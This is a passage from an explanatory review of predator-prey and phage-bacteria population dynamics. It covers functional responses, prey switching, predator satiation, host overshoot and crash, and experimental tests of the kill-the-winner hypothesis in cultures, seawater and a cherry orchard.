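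Some models replace the number of prey with the number of prey per predator, because predators may get in one another's way. *Complex dynamics near extinction in a predator-prey model with ratio dependence* (2023) gives the same three shapes using this ratio. The conclusions for a fixed number of predators stay the same, but extra predators add less to the total killed in these models.

*Functional Response and Stability in Predator-Prey Systems* proposes that predation is stabilising at a given prey density if the functional response divided by the number of prey is increasing at that density. Type I and II responses never meet this condition, while type III responses meet it up to a density of 1/√(ah), at which each predator kills at half its maximum rate.

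Suppose ten predators can each eat at most ten prey a day. The next table shows each prey's daily risk of death. For types I and II, a is 0.01 per day. Type III predators reach half their maximum rate at 1,000 prey.

| Prey present | Type I | Type II | Type III |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

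If the prey grow by 4 per cent a day, type I predators eliminate any population below 2,500 and lose control of any larger one. For type II predators, the threshold is 1,500. Only type III predators can hold the prey at a steady level. A population that starts below 2,000 settles at 500, where the growth rate equals the risk of being eaten, but one that starts above 2,000 escapes control.

Real predators can combine both kinds of response. In *The components of predation as revealed by a study of predation*, Holling (1957) studied two species of shrew and a deer mouse that eat the cocoons of the European pine sawfly, an insect pest of pine trees. As cocoons became denser, he combined the change in how many each animal ate with the change in the number of animals. Even with this numerical response included, the percentage of cocoons eaten rose at first and then fell, and the peak came at a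 different density for each species. His model suggested that such a peak can regulate the prey under certain conditions.

### Predators that switch to the common prey

A predator with several kinds of prey might also turn its attention to whichever is most common. Ecologists had long assumed that predators do this, and Murdoch (1969), in *Switching in General Predators*, tested it with sea-shore snails that drill into mussels and barnacles. He first worked out what to expect from a snail that does not switch. Such a snail may have a preference, but the preference stays the same:

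*Ratio of the two prey eaten = c × ratio of the two prey offered*

The constant c measures the preference. Without it, a predator that likes the more common prey would seem to be switching. With c = 1, a snail offered five mussels for every barnacle should eat them in that ratio. A switching snail would eat more than five mussels per barnacle, and when barnacles were the more common prey, it would eat a larger proportion of barnacles than it was offered.

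Snails of the genus *Thais* strongly preferred one species of mussel to another, by a factor of about 9.5 in one experiment. They did not switch, and Murdoch could not train them to. As the number of preferred mussels in a box of 36 rose from 6 to 30, the share of them that the snails attacked each week fell from 25 to 15 per cent, so each preferred mussel was safer when its species was more common.

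*Acanthina* snails had only a weak preference between mussels and barnacles. Individual snails formed habits, but in an ordinary mixed box they did not consistently favour the more common prey. Murdoch thought the boxes were too small, because a snail soon met both kinds of prey. On a shore, a common species often forms large patches where a snail might eat several meals in a row and get used to that species.

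Murdoch imitated the patches by feeding some snails only barnacles and others only mussels for four weeks, then gave them mixtures for five weeks. The barnacle-trained snails, offered 30 barnacles and 6 mussels a week, ate 94 per cent barnacles, although barnacles were 83 per cent of the food. The mussel-trained snails, offered the opposite mixture, ate 172 prey, of which one was a barnacle. The weekly risk to a barnacle, calculated from Murdoch's counts, was 0.6 per cent with 6 barnacles in the box and mussel-trained snails, 14 per cent with 18 barnacles and untrained snails, and 16 per cent with 30 barnacles and barnacle-trained snails. Most of the increase came before barnacles outnumbered mussels, so in this experiment switching lowered the risk to rare prey more than it raised the risk to very common prey.

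This is good evidence that snails can switch, but Murdoch had first trained them to eat one kind of prey. Untrained snails did not switch when he offered them both kinds in cages on the shore. Switching also took weeks. After he moved barnacle-trained snails to a mixture rich in mussels, barnacles fell from 81 per cent of their diet in the first week to 14 per cent in the fifth. Mussel-trained snails in a barnacle-rich mixture had still not switched after five weeks, possibly because the later barnacles were less attractive.

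Fish seem to switch more readily. Murdoch, Avery and Smyth (1975), in *Switching in Predatory Fish*, gave guppies fruit flies on the water's surface and worms on the bottom, and changed the ratio gradually from 4:1 to 1:4 over 12 days. The guppies attacked the more common prey disproportionately, so its risk of attack rose with its density. They switched by spending more time at the surface when more of the food was there. This mechanism works only if the two prey live in different places, so predators might not switch in this way to a newly common type that lives among the old ones.

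### Escape by saturation

Switching changes which prey a predator kills, but not how many it can kill in a day. Let K be the largest number of prey that all the enemies together can remove per day. However they choose their targets, the population then grows by at least

*rN − K per day,*

which is positive whenever N is above K/r. The ten predators in the earlier example can kill 100 prey a day between them, so prey that grow by 4 per cent a day escape for certain above 100/0.04 = 2,500.

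A small difference in starting size can determine whether a population is controlled or escapes. If the predators always kill 100 a day, a population of 2,400 will be gone in about 80 days. A population of 2,600 will grow, slowly at first, because its excess over the escape size of 2,500 starts at 100 and doubles every 17 days.

K/r is an upper limit on the prey population that enemies can control, since it assumes that they always kill at full capacity. Predators that spend time searching lose control at smaller populations, 1,500 for type II and 2,000 for type III in the example. The limit depends directly on the prey's growth rate, unlike the formula for a phage's steady state. Prey that grow twice as fast escape at half the population size, so a fixed number of enemies has the least control over the fastest-growing prey. The same arithmetic would apply to a team that can remove only a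 limited number of copies of a computer worm each day.

Two changes could bring an escaped population back under control. Crowding may lower r until K/r exceeds the population again, in which case much of the control comes from a lack of resources. Or the enemies may multiply and raise K, which phages can do very quickly.

Birds cannot multiply nearly that fast, and periodical cicadas benefit from this. The young live underground for 13 or 17 years, then the adults emerge together in enormous numbers for a few weeks. Williams, Smith and Stephen (1993), in *Emergence of 13-Yr Periodical Cicadas*, estimated that birds ate only about 15 per cent of the adults in one emergence. The birds seemed to be full for several weeks, and by the time they were hunting harder to feed their young, few cicadas were left. Deaths from predation rose to nearly 100 per cent as cicada density declined in June.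 Adult cicadas do not multiply during those weeks, so the escape size K/r does not strictly apply, but the limit K does. If the birds had eaten the same number from an emergence a seventh of the size, they would have eaten all of it.

*Increased Reproductive Success at High Densities and Predator Satiation For Periodical Cicadas* compared sites, using the wings that birds discard as a rough measure of how many cicadas they ate. Sites with more birds had more discarded wings. Sites with more cicadas had neither more discarded wings nor more birds, so the birds had not gathered or multiplied in response, and each cicada was safer where cicadas were denser. These results agree with the estimates from the single emergence.

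Some evidence also suggests that birds do not catch up between emergences. Scientific American describes an analysis of 45 years of survey counts for 15 bird species that might eat cicadas. The counts were significantly lower in emergence years. The cause is harder to establish, because 45 years include only a few emergences in any one place. A researcher quoted in the article said scepticism was understandable.

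### How far a host overshoots before its phages catch up

The only obvious limit on phage numbers is the supply of hosts, so the main obstacle for phages is the time they need to multiply. A host population that has just reached its threshold abundance may have very few phages around it, because until then they were dying faster than they multiplied. The host population keeps growing until phages are common enough to stop it. The Lotka–Volterra equations give its peak abundance.

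Let x be the number of hosts divided by the threshold, and y the number of phages divided by their steady-state number. In these units the equations become:

*Change in x per hour = rx(1 − y)*

*Change in y per hour = dy(x − 1)*

In the second line, d is still the loss rate, and it multiplies y(x − 1). The host starts at x = 1 with its phages at a small fraction v of their steady level, so y = v. It stops growing when y reaches 1. To connect these two moments without tracking time, divide one equation by the other and put the terms in y on one side and those in x on the other. Writing Δy and Δx for very small changes, this gives:

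*r(1/y − 1)Δy = d(1 − 1/x)Δx*

Adding up the small changes, with y going from v to 1 and x from 1 to its peak, gives:

*x − 1 − ln x = (r/d)(ln(1/v) − 1 + v)*

Here x is the host's peak as a multiple of the threshold, and ln is the natural logarithm. In the earlier chemostat example, the phages' total loss rate was 0.112 per hour. If the phages start at a millionth of their steady level, the right-hand side is about 57 for a host with r = 0.5 per hour, and the host peaks at 62 times the threshold. The table gives x for other cases.

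| Phages at the start, as a fraction of steady level | r = 0.1 per hour | r = 0.5 per hour | r = 1.0 per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1.7 | 2.9 | 4.1 |
| One tenth | 3.5 | 9.5 | 16 |
| One thousandth | 8.4 | 31 | 58 |
| One millionth | 15 | 62 | 120 |

Growth rate has no direct effect on a host's steady state, but it strongly affects the peak. Doubling the growth rate r nearly doubles a high peak. The starting number of phages matters much less, because phages multiply quickly once hosts are common. Starting with a thousand times as many phages roughly halves the peak.

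In the chemostat, the phosphate can support a host population only about 21 times the threshold. The fastest host and the host with r = 0.5 would therefore both run out of phosphate before phages that started at a thousandth or a millionth of their steady level could stop them. When phages start at a millionth, the host with r = 0.5 takes about six hours to grow from the threshold to this limit, while its phages increase only about 45-fold. The phages would need another four or five hours to reach their steady level. During that time the host has the phosphate to itself, although its phages will later reduce its numbers.

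A lower phage loss rate reduces the peak in host numbers only slightly, because it lowers the threshold but raises the ratio of peak to threshold by almost the same factor. With r = 0.5 and a start at one millionth, the unrestricted peak is about 1.2 billion hosts per litre in the chemostat. If decay at 0.012 per hour were the only loss, as in the sea, the peak would be about 1.1 billion, although the threshold would be only about a tenth as high. A more infectious phage or one with a larger burst size lowers the peak substantially.

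The formula leaves out the delay between infection and lysis, so its peaks are too low. At 60 times the threshold, it gives a phage growth rate of 6.6 per hour, or a doubling about every six minutes, which is impossible for a phage that needs half an hour to burst a cell. With an average delay of half an hour, the rate would be about 2.7 per hour, and a rough calculation puts the peak for r = 0.5 at over 100 times the threshold instead of 62. The formula also assumes a single, well-mixed host that does not evolve resistance.

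### The crash after the peak

When the host population peaks, its phages are still increasing, because there are far more hosts than the phages need to maintain their numbers. In the example that starts at one millionth, the phages reach about 17 times their steady level, and the host population collapses. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the host's low point depends only on its peak, because both give the same value of x − 1 − ln x, where x is the host population divided by its steady level.

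- A host with r = 0.1 per hour, which peaks at 15 times the threshold, would fall to about 75 cells per litre.

- A host that the phosphate stops at 21 times the threshold would fall to about 0.3 cells per litre, if it resumed growing at r = 0.5 as soon as lysis freed some phosphate.

- A host that really reached 62 times the threshold would fall to about one cell in a billion billion litres.

The last two would be extinct in a one-litre flask, unless a resistant mutant took over first. After a severe enough overshoot, a phage may eliminate both the winner and itself instead of holding the winner down.

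In *Frequency Locking to Environmental Forcing Suppresses Oscillatory Extinction in Phage-Bacteria Interactions*, Luo, Wu and Guan (2026) simulated this danger in a fuller model that includes a resource ceiling and an average half-hour delay before lysis. They counted a population as extinct if it fell below one individual per millilitre.

More effective phages produced less stable outcomes. A phage with a threshold (calculated from the study's parameters) of about a sixth of the resource ceiling settled into a steady state with its host. A phage with a threshold below 1 per cent of the ceiling produced endless cycles, whose low points could end in extinction. Fast growth helped bacteria survive when phages infected poorly, but slow growers survived more often when phages infected well, because their populations swung less. This fits the overshoot formula, in which a high r gives a high peak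 and a deep crash.

Luo and colleagues then made the resource ceiling rise and fall regularly, as it might with days or seasons. Under strong infection, this could save bacteria that would die out in constant conditions. The population's swings synchronized with the changes in the ceiling and became smaller. When the ceiling varied by only 10 per cent, this prevented extinction mainly if the ceiling's rhythm was close to a whole multiple of the population's own. Larger variations worked over a wider range of rhythms. Under weak infection, the changing ceiling made the population's early swings large enough to kill off bacteria that would otherwise have survived.

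The extinction cut-off of one cell per millilitre probably exaggerates the danger in open water, where a cubic metre at that density still contains a million cells. It is more realistic for a test tube or a drop of water in soil.

### Random extinctions and sudden collapses

Chance alone can drive small populations extinct, even without large swings in their numbers, as it did in the simulation by Xue and Goldenfeld described earlier. Mutation prevented the collapse in that simulation, but only high mutation rates kept every strain near its steady state.

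With very little mutation, everything can die out before a useful mutant appears. At intermediate rates, most strains stay close to extinction, while a mutant that happens to meet few phages multiplies quickly and dominates. Its phages then multiply and reduce its numbers, and another strain replaces it. Xue and Goldenfeld call this intermediate case winner-alternating. The community stays diverse over time, but each winner falls only after dominating for a while. They suggest testing this by engineering bacteria with an adjustable mutation rate.

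A series of winners does not by itself show that enemies target winners. *Diversity waves in collapse-driven population dynamics* (Maslov and Sneppen, 2015) models species that share one resource and suffer sudden collapses, perhaps because a new phage arrives. Every species has the same chance of collapse, however abundant it is. After each collapse, the survivors grow to fill the space, and a tiny population of a new species appears.

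The result is a repeating wave. Random collapses remove the common species one by one until a single species has nearly all the resources. When that species collapses, many small populations expand together and diversity jumps. With N species, a wave lasts roughly N ln N collapses, or about 60 for 20 species. An observer who saw only the dominant species crash might conclude that something had singled it out. To find out whether it had, the observer would have to compare how often common and rare species crash.

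A later model makes the chance of collapse proportional to abundance, as the kill-the-winner hypothesis suggests. Fast growers reach large numbers more often and so collapse more often, which cancels their advantage. If each collapse cuts a species to a thousandth of its size, a species that gains on the community by 10 per cent a day needs about 69 days to recover. One that gains by 20 per cent needs about 35, so it can survive twice as many collapses in the same time. Several species can coexist in this model, and more frequent collapses allow more of them to do so.

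The slowest growers still die out in this version because, unlike the resistant strains in the steady-state models, they have no better defences to make up for their slow growth. The fast growers that persist are not rare on average. Each species' average share of the community equals its share of the collapses, so the species that enemies strike most often is also the most abundant over time.

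## Testing the hypothesis with and without viruses

An experiment can test whether viruses single out the fastest-growing population by dividing one community between several vessels and removing the viruses from some of them, with all other conditions kept the same. If viruses do single it out, the fastest grower should do better without them, slower-growing types should decline, and the community should become less diverse.

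When comparing a community with and without viruses, it is hard to keep everything else the same. In a laboratory culture, the experimenter chooses every strain and can add a phage or leave it out. But nobody can remove the viruses from seawater without also disturbing the water and its bacteria. The cleanest tests therefore use communities of only two or three strains.

### Chemostats with known strains

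Levin, Stewart and Chao (1977), in *Resource-limited growth, competition, and predation*, compared a mathematical model with glucose-fed chemostat cultures of *E. coli* and its phage T2. Bacteria and phages coexisted steadily, and their densities and the amount of unused glucose were close to the model's predictions. But with the measured rates of growth and infection, the model also predicted swings that would widen until the populations died out, which did not happen. Something missing from the model, perhaps cells sheltering on the vessel walls, seems to have damped the swings. The crashes calculated in the previous section may therefore be too severe for real cultures.

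The same team also grew T2 with two strains of *E. coli*, one sensitive and one resistant, and all three populations persisted. The model allows this if the resistant strain grows more slowly, as in the earlier phosphate example. The two strains came from different laboratory lines, so they differed in more than resistance.

The model also implies that if the resistant strain becomes slightly sensitive to the phage, it may displace the original strain entirely. The phages it produces would kill the original strain faster than that strain can grow, which would be another case of what Mitarai and colleagues call eliminating the winner.

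Chao, Levin and Stewart (1977), in *A Complex Community in a Simple Habitat*, came closer to a with-and-without comparison. They used the phage T7 and let both sides evolve, which produced two mutant bacteria and a mutant phage:

| Strain | Original phage | Mutant phage |
|---|---|---|
| Original bacterium | Infects | Infects |
| First mutant | Cannot infect | Infects |
| Second mutant | Cannot infect | Cannot infect |

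Without phages, the original bacterium had a marked advantage over both mutants. With phages, the cultures could settle in either of two states. In one, the original bacterium and the first mutant lived with both phages, and glucose was left over because lysis kept the bacteria too rare to use it up. In the other, the second mutant was also present, so most of the bacteria were resistant and little glucose remained.

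The strain that wins without phages is in the minority when phages and a resistant competitor are present, which is good evidence for the growth claim. The result also suggests checking other populations for unused food. If there is plenty, something other than food is limiting their growth.

The experiment also supports one of the trade-offs that nested infection requires. On the original bacterium, the original phage had a clear advantage over the mutant phage with the broader host range. The evidence for the other trade-off is less clear. The first mutant bacterium loses cells to a phage that cannot infect the second, so it should need to grow faster than the second to persist beside it. But Chao and colleagues detected no difference in growth between the two. Either the difference was too small to measure, or new mutations kept replenishing the first mutant, or it was slowly disappearing.

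### More food, more resistant cells

Changing the food supply is another way to find out what limits a population. The formula for a phage-limited host contains no term for food, so extra food should increase the number of phages but not the number of hosts. A resistant strain is limited by food, so extra food should make it more abundant.

Bohannan and Lenski (1999), in *Effect of prey heterogeneity on the response of a model food chain*, tested this with *E. coli* and the phage T4 in chemostats. They found that resistant bacteria can shift control of the community from the phage towards the food supply. Their second study, *The relative importance of competition and predation varies with productivity* (2000), examined the theory that competition matters most in poor habitats and predation matters more in rich ones.

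The earlier chemostat example shows why one might expect this. The phage holds its host to 19 million cells per litre, whatever the food supply. If the medium can support 20 million cells per litre, nearly all will be the sensitive strain. At 40 million, a resistant strain can make up about half, and at 400 million it will make up about 95 per cent. The phage is equally effective in all three cases, but because the sensitive strain dominates in poor medium and is rare in rich medium, an experimenter who tested only one nutrient concentration could easily misjudge the phage's effect.

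### Two strains, one phage and a surface

In all these experiments, the slower strain survived because some phage could not infect it. Ruan, Vinod and Johnson (2025), in *Phage-mediated peripheral kill-the-winner facilitates the maintenance of costly antibiotic resistance*, tested a case where the phage infects both strains about equally well. In a stirred culture, such a phage should kill both strains at the same rate, so the faster one would still outcompete the slower one.

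In one experiment, a mixture of equal numbers of antibiotic-sensitive and antibiotic-resistant *E. coli* spread over agar for ten days, with or without the phage T6. The agar contained no antibiotics, so resistance only slowed growth. Without phages, the resistant cells fell from half of the mixture to less than 0.7 per cent of the colony's area. With phages, the share of a tetracycline-resistant strain was almost ten times as large as it was without them. The strain also covered a larger area, although the colony was smaller.

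Ruan and colleagues attribute this to the cells' positions in the colony. A colony grows mainly at its edge, where nutrients are plentiful, and fast growers crowd slower cells out of that zone. But phages in the surroundings reach the edge first, so they kill mostly fast growers, even without the narrow host range that the hypothesis usually requires.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the effect. The team counted killed cells in a computer simulation, not in the colonies, and the simulation represents lysis by removing cells from the edge. It therefore shows that killing at the edge would be enough to produce the effect, but not how much of the killing in real colonies happens there. In the simulations, the effect remained when the team compared colonies of equal size, so it doesn't seem to arise merely because phages kept the colonies small and gave the fast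 strain less opportunity to pull ahead. Smaller colonies also would not easily explain the larger area of the tetracycline-resistant strain.

The phages also gave the slow strain only limited protection, and it covered at most about 7 per cent of the colony. A streptomycin-resistant strain, which grew even more slowly, did not benefit at all. In the simulations, phages helped most when resistance slowed growth only slightly. So a phage can offset a small growth advantage at the edge of a colony, but probably not a large one. Phage therapy, which uses phages to treat bacterial infections, might therefore help antibiotic-resistant bacteria to persist by killing the fast growers.

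### Enriching seawater without removing its viruses

Natural communities have far more types of bacteria and phages than these cultures. One way to study them is to leave the viruses in and change the nutrients. Sandaa and colleagues (2009) did this in *Viral control of bacterial biodiversity*, using mesocosms, which are large enclosures of natural water.

Using models of the kind described earlier, they predicted that a change in the limiting nutrient would change which bacteria, and therefore which viruses, do well. The number of coexisting pairs of hosts and viruses would change much less. As predicted, the composition of the viral community differed between treatments and varied closely with that of the bacteria, while the number of viral populations was the same in every treatment.

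The close match between viruses and bacteria is weak evidence that viruses affect diversity, because viruses need hosts and would follow them anyway. The constant number of viral populations is more interesting, because there is no obvious reason to expect it. But a counting method that detects only the most common viruses might give similar numbers in every enclosure. We also cannot tell how many types of bacteria would have survived without viruses, because every enclosure contained them.

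### Diluting the viruses in deep-sea water

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Viral control of biomass and diversity of bacterioplankton in the deep sea*, reduced the viruses in some of their samples. They collected water from a depth of 2,000 metres in the western Pacific and passed it through a filter with holes one micrometre wide, which lets through most bacteria and viruses. They then diluted it about tenfold, using seawater that still contained viruses for two 20-litre bottles and seawater filtered finely enough to remove them for two others. They kept the bottles in the dark at about 2 °C for 12 days.

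| | More viruses | Fewer viruses |
|---|---|---|
| Viruses per ml at the start | 583,000 | 355,000 |
| Bacteria per ml at the start | 21,000 | 15,000 |
| Diversity of all bacteria, day 12 | 4.7 | 2.0 |
| Diversity of active bacteria, day 12 | 3.9 | 3.1 |

The diversity figures are Shannon index values, which rise with the number of types and with how evenly the individuals are spread among them. The original water scored 5.7. If the index uses logarithms to base 2, 5.7 corresponds to 52 equally common types, 4.7 to 26, and 2.0 to four. By the last days, the bottles with fewer viruses also had 3.2 times as many bacteria. Cells rich in DNA and RNA, which are probably the more active ones, made up about 70 per cent of that difference.

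The large difference in diversity supports the diversity claim because it suggests that the viruses killed some types faster than others. If they had killed every type at the same rate, there would have been fewer bacteria, but the ratios between the types, and therefore the diversity, would have stayed much the same.

It is harder to tell whether those types were the fast growers. Gammaproteobacteria, a class of bacteria that often takes over in bottles because some of its members grow quickly, made up about 80 per cent of the community in the bottles with more viruses, while Alphaproteobacteria dominated in the bottles with fewer. The simplest version of the hypothesis predicts the opposite. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some Alphaproteobacteria, such as *Sulfitobacter*, could have outcompeted the others once the viruses were diluted. That would resolve the conflict, but nobody measured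 each type's growth rate.

Thingstad and Lignell's models assumed that grazers fix the total number. The first filter would have removed most of the grazers, so the increase in total numbers does not contradict those models.

#### What the filters and bottles change

The original water held 1.7 million viruses per millilitre. One set of bottles began with about a third of that concentration and the other with about a fifth, so the experiment compared two reduced levels of virus that differed less than twofold at the start. The difference grew to about fourfold by the end, as viruses multiplied in the first set and slowly decayed in the second. The results may therefore understate the effect of removing every virus.

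Other differences between the bottles could have exaggerated the effect of viruses. A filter that stops viruses also stops large dissolved molecules that bacteria might use as food. The water with viruses had gone through a coarser filter, which very small bacteria can pass through. If some did, they would have added types of bacteria to the bottles with more viruses. They might also explain why those bottles started with more bacteria. Zhang and colleagues measured diversity before they filled the bottles and assumed that both treatments started with the same mix.

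A better control would add the same virus concentrate to every bottle, but with the viruses inactivated beforehand for half of the bottles. The water would then be almost identical except for the viruses' ability to infect. Even this control could not show whether some types of bacteria benefited because viruses killed their competitors or because lysis released cell contents that they could feed on.

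The bottles favour bacteria that respond quickly. Dilution leaves more food for each cell, and deep-sea bacteria also lose their normal high pressure. Diversity fell from 5.7 to 4.7 even in the bottles with more viruses, which shows how much confinement alone can reduce it. Zhang and colleagues argue that confinement affected both treatments equally, so the difference between them must come from the viruses. That is reasonable for the direction of the viruses' effect, but its size is less certain, because bottles that encourage fast growers give viruses more winners to kill than they would find in the deep sea. Each treatment also had only two bottles.

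### Spraying phages in a cherry orchard

Adding phages outdoors removes the need for filters and bottles. In *Impact of Phage Therapy on Pseudomonas syringae pv. syringae and Plant Microbiome*, Papp‐Rupar, Grace and colleagues (2025) studied a bacterium that causes canker in cherry trees. They divided 20 trees in an English orchard into four groups and sprayed selected leaves and shoots in each group with the bacterium, a mixture of five phages, both, or a harmless salt solution.

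The phages multiplied and were still present after 30 days where the team had also sprayed the pathogen, but disappeared within days where it had not. So the phages depended on their host, but they controlled it poorly. The only significant drop in bacterial numbers was on shoots, two days after spraying, and by day 30 the numbers had risen in every group. This is partly because the counts included related bacteria that already lived on the trees and that the phages could not infect.

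After 30 days, leaves sprayed with both pathogen and phages had slightly more types of bacteria, in slightly more even proportions, than leaves sprayed with the pathogen alone. On leaves without added pathogen, the phages barely affected diversity, and they did not change the total quantity of bacteria on any of the leaves. Some other *Pseudomonas* bacteria became more common, and Papp‐Rupar and colleagues think these bacteria may have moved into the space that the pathogen lost.

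This fits the abundance and diversity claims, but it does not test the growth claim. The pathogen was abundant because the team had sprayed it on in large numbers, and it may not have been the fastest grower on the leaves. Papp-Rupar and colleagues also cite a trial in which phages reduced *E. coli* in the human gut without changing overall diversity. *E. coli* is usually a small part of that community, so its decline would leave little room for others. A diversity index can therefore miss a phage's effect on its host.

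### Why cultures become resistant and natural hosts seem not to

In laboratory cultures, phages often stop controlling bacterial numbers within days. Harcombe and Bull describe a long history of experiments in which phages only briefly reduced the population of a single bacterial species. Resistant cells then became abundant despite growing more slowly, even when the phages evolved to overcome the resistance.

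A rough calculation shows why resistance evolves so quickly in a flask. *Factors Affecting Phage–Bacteria Coevolution Dynamics* (Jdeed, Kravchuk and Tikunova, 2025) gives a bacterial mutation rate of about one in ten billion per DNA letter per division. Suppose a change to any of 100 letters would disable the molecule a phage attaches to. A flask with ten billion cells would have produced about 100 resistance mutations before the phage arrived. A single resistant cell that divides every half hour could have a billion descendants in 15 hours. At sea, a strain with 2 million cells per litre would produce one such mutant per generation in every 50 litres of water. If that mutant's descendants divided once a day, they would take a month to reach a billion, and grazers might eat them first.

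Resistance should build up more slowly in nature than in cultures, but bacteria and phages have had far more than a month there. Natural waters nevertheless contain many phages, which must have susceptible hosts. Thingstad attributes this contrast to most cultures being at an early stage of the arms race, but this is one of several explanations.

Harcombe and Bull suspected that the lack of competitors was responsible. When a phage kills most of the cells in a pure culture, the surviving mutants have all the food to themselves. In a mixed community, a species that the phage cannot infect may use the food first, so a slow-growing mutant may never become common.

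The cherry pathogen shows that competition cannot be the whole explanation. It readily evolves resistance in rich broth. But when Papp‐Rupar and colleagues grew it with phages on detached cherry leaves, moving the survivors to fresh leaves every three days for four rounds, the original phages could still kill all the bacteria the team tested. The researchers had sterilised the leaf surfaces, so few competitors could hold back a resistant mutant.

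Resistance may harm bacteria more on a leaf than in broth. Phages often attach to structures that bacteria need for other purposes, and a mutant that has lost one may cope in a flask but fail on a plant. In other studies, phage-resistant mutants of bacteria that attack rice, potatoes and tomatoes caused less disease than their parent strains. Jdeed and colleagues describe a similar effect in *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. Some of its phages attach to pili, which are hair-like structures on the cell. Losing the pili stops these phages but impairs the cell's movement, so resistance to them did not build up steadily, whereas resistance to phages that attach to other surface molecules did.

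Phages may also have trouble reaching their hosts on a leaf, which would reduce the benefit of resistance. On the detached leaves, phage numbers fell from about 100 million per millilitre in the first round to 10,000 in the fourth, although nearly 100 million bacteria per millilitre remained and those tested were still susceptible. In a well-mixed flask with that many susceptible bacteria, phages would multiply rapidly, so many of the bacteria on the leaves were probably in places the phages did not reach.

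The team found no resistant bacteria in the orchard, but they tested only three colonies per sample, or 15 from each kind of tissue on each sampling day. If 10 per cent of the bacteria had been resistant, there would still be about a one in five chance that none of the 15 was. A resistant minority could therefore have been present on any given day, though not a takeover of the kind seen in flasks.

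Resistance can also be incomplete enough for phages to persist. Guet, Levin and co-workers studied cultures in which resistant bacteria had taken over and food had come to limit the population. The phages could not multiply on resistant cells, but they persisted because some of those cells kept reverting to susceptible ones. The presence of phages and a few susceptible cells therefore does not show that phages are limiting a population.

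Finally, most experiments are too short to show what happens after resistance first appears. Jdeed and colleagues report that short experiments usually produce an arms race, which increasingly reduces the fitness of both bacteria and phages. In longer experiments, such as one that followed *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage for 60 rounds, the arms race gives way to fluctuating selection, in which bacteria gain resistance to currently common phages and lose resistance to others.

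Something similar seems to happen on horse chestnut trees. Researchers collected phages from the leaves of eight trees monthly for six months and tested them on bacteria from different dates. The phages were best at infecting bacteria from the same time or the recent past, and worse at infecting older ones. In an arms race, later phages should infect earlier bacteria at least as well as current ones. The bacteria had probably been evolving resistance all season, but to a changing set of phages, so they remained susceptible to the phages around them.

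## Measuring which microbes are killed in natural seawater

Phages can hold down a fast grower in laboratory cultures, but only measurements at sea can show how often this happens there. Winter, Bouvier and colleagues (2010), in *Trade-Offs between Competition and Defense Specialists among Unicellular Planktonic Organisms*, concluded that laboratory and field studies supported many aspects of the kill-the-winner hypothesis, but that nobody had yet tested it thoroughly. They thought the hardest things to measure were how fast each competing population takes up nutrients, how readily each virus attaches to its host, and how fast each virus decays. Without the last two, researchers cannot calculate a natural population's threshold abundance and compare it with the actual number of cells.

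Later studies have mostly tried a more direct approach, estimating how fast each type of bacterium dies. They use four main methods, each with its own weakness.

| Method | What it measures | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Counts over time | Births minus deaths | Rapid births can hide rapid deaths |
| Dilution experiments | Growth and mortality of each type, over about a day in bottles | An error in one rate produces a matching error in the other |
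| RNA released by burst cells | Recent lysis of each type | Cells differ in how much RNA they contain, and viruses are not the only cause of bursting |
| Counts of infected cells | Share of cells that contain a known virus | It misses other viruses, and gives a death rate only if one knows how long an infection lasts |

### Why counts over time hide most deaths

A population in which every cell divides daily and half the cells then die has the same count each day as one in which nothing happens. Brüwer, Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *In situ cell division and mortality rates of SAR11, SAR86, Bacteroidetes*, separated births from deaths during a spring bloom of algae in 2020 off Helgoland, an island in the North Sea. Under the microscope, they counted the cells whose DNA had already gathered in two places, a sign that a cell is about to divide. They used dilution experiments on five days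 to convert the share of such cells into a division rate, then calculated:

*Death rate = division rate − net growth rate*

Net growth rates mostly stayed between −0.6 and 0.5 per day, but SAR11, for example, divided at up to 1.9 per day. At that rate, its numbers would have multiplied several times over in a day if no cells had died. Instead, they fell by about half as its division rate climbed to this peak in March. Someone with only the counts might have concluded that SAR11 was short of food.

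The results support the claim that enemies kill the fastest growers. SAR11 divided at a rate of more than 1 per day on 43 of 53 sampling days, while another group, SAR86, stayed below 0.5 per day on 52 of them. If both had died at the same rate, SAR11 would have gained on SAR86 more than a hundredfold every ten days. It did not gain nearly that much, so SAR11 must have died faster. The SAR86 rates may be too low, because their calibration depends heavily on one data point, but SAR86 also did not exceed 0.6 per day in the dilution experiments.

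This reasoning does not show what kills the microbes, because in any community whose composition holds steady, the types that divide faster must also die faster, whatever the cause. Brüwer and colleagues compared the microbes' death rates with grazing rates from the dilution experiments and concluded that grazing could explain most of the deaths, though viruses might be important in a few cases.

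### How a dilution experiment works

A dilution experiment estimates mortality by thinning out the enemies and measuring how much better the bacteria do. Connors, Coker and colleagues (2026), in *An Explicit Test of Kill the Winner*, used this procedure in Antarctica:

1. They strained 30 litres of seawater through a mesh with 200-micrometre holes to remove large grazers.

2. They passed half of it through a 0.2-micrometre filter, which stops most bacteria and the single-celled grazers that eat them, but not most viruses.

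3. They passed half of that filtered water through a much finer filter that also stops viruses.

4. They mixed unfiltered seawater with one or the other kind of filtered water in several proportions, with three half-litre bottles for each mixture.

5. They kept the bottles in the dark at 1.5 °C for 24 hours, counted the bacteria at the start and end, and calculated each bottle's net growth rate.

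In a bottle with half unfiltered and half filtered water, the enemies are half as dense, so each bacterium should meet half as many. Dissolved food should be about the same in every bottle, because the filtered water comes from the same sea. If so, the net growth rate follows a straight line:

*Net growth = growth without enemies − mortality × fraction of unfiltered water*

The slope of the line gives the mortality. Extending the line to zero unfiltered water gives the growth rate without enemies. In this invented example, all rates are per day:

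| Unfiltered water | Net growth, grazers diluted | Net growth, grazers and viruses diluted |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| 0% (line extended) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Diluting the grazers raises the bacteria's net growth rate by up to 0.6 per day, so grazers kill bacteria at 0.6 per day. Diluting both grazers and viruses raises it by up to 0.8 per day, so viruses account for the remaining 0.2. To get separate rates for each type of bacterium, researchers sequence a gene from the bacteria in each bottle, then estimate each type's abundance by multiplying its share of the sequences by the total bacterial count.

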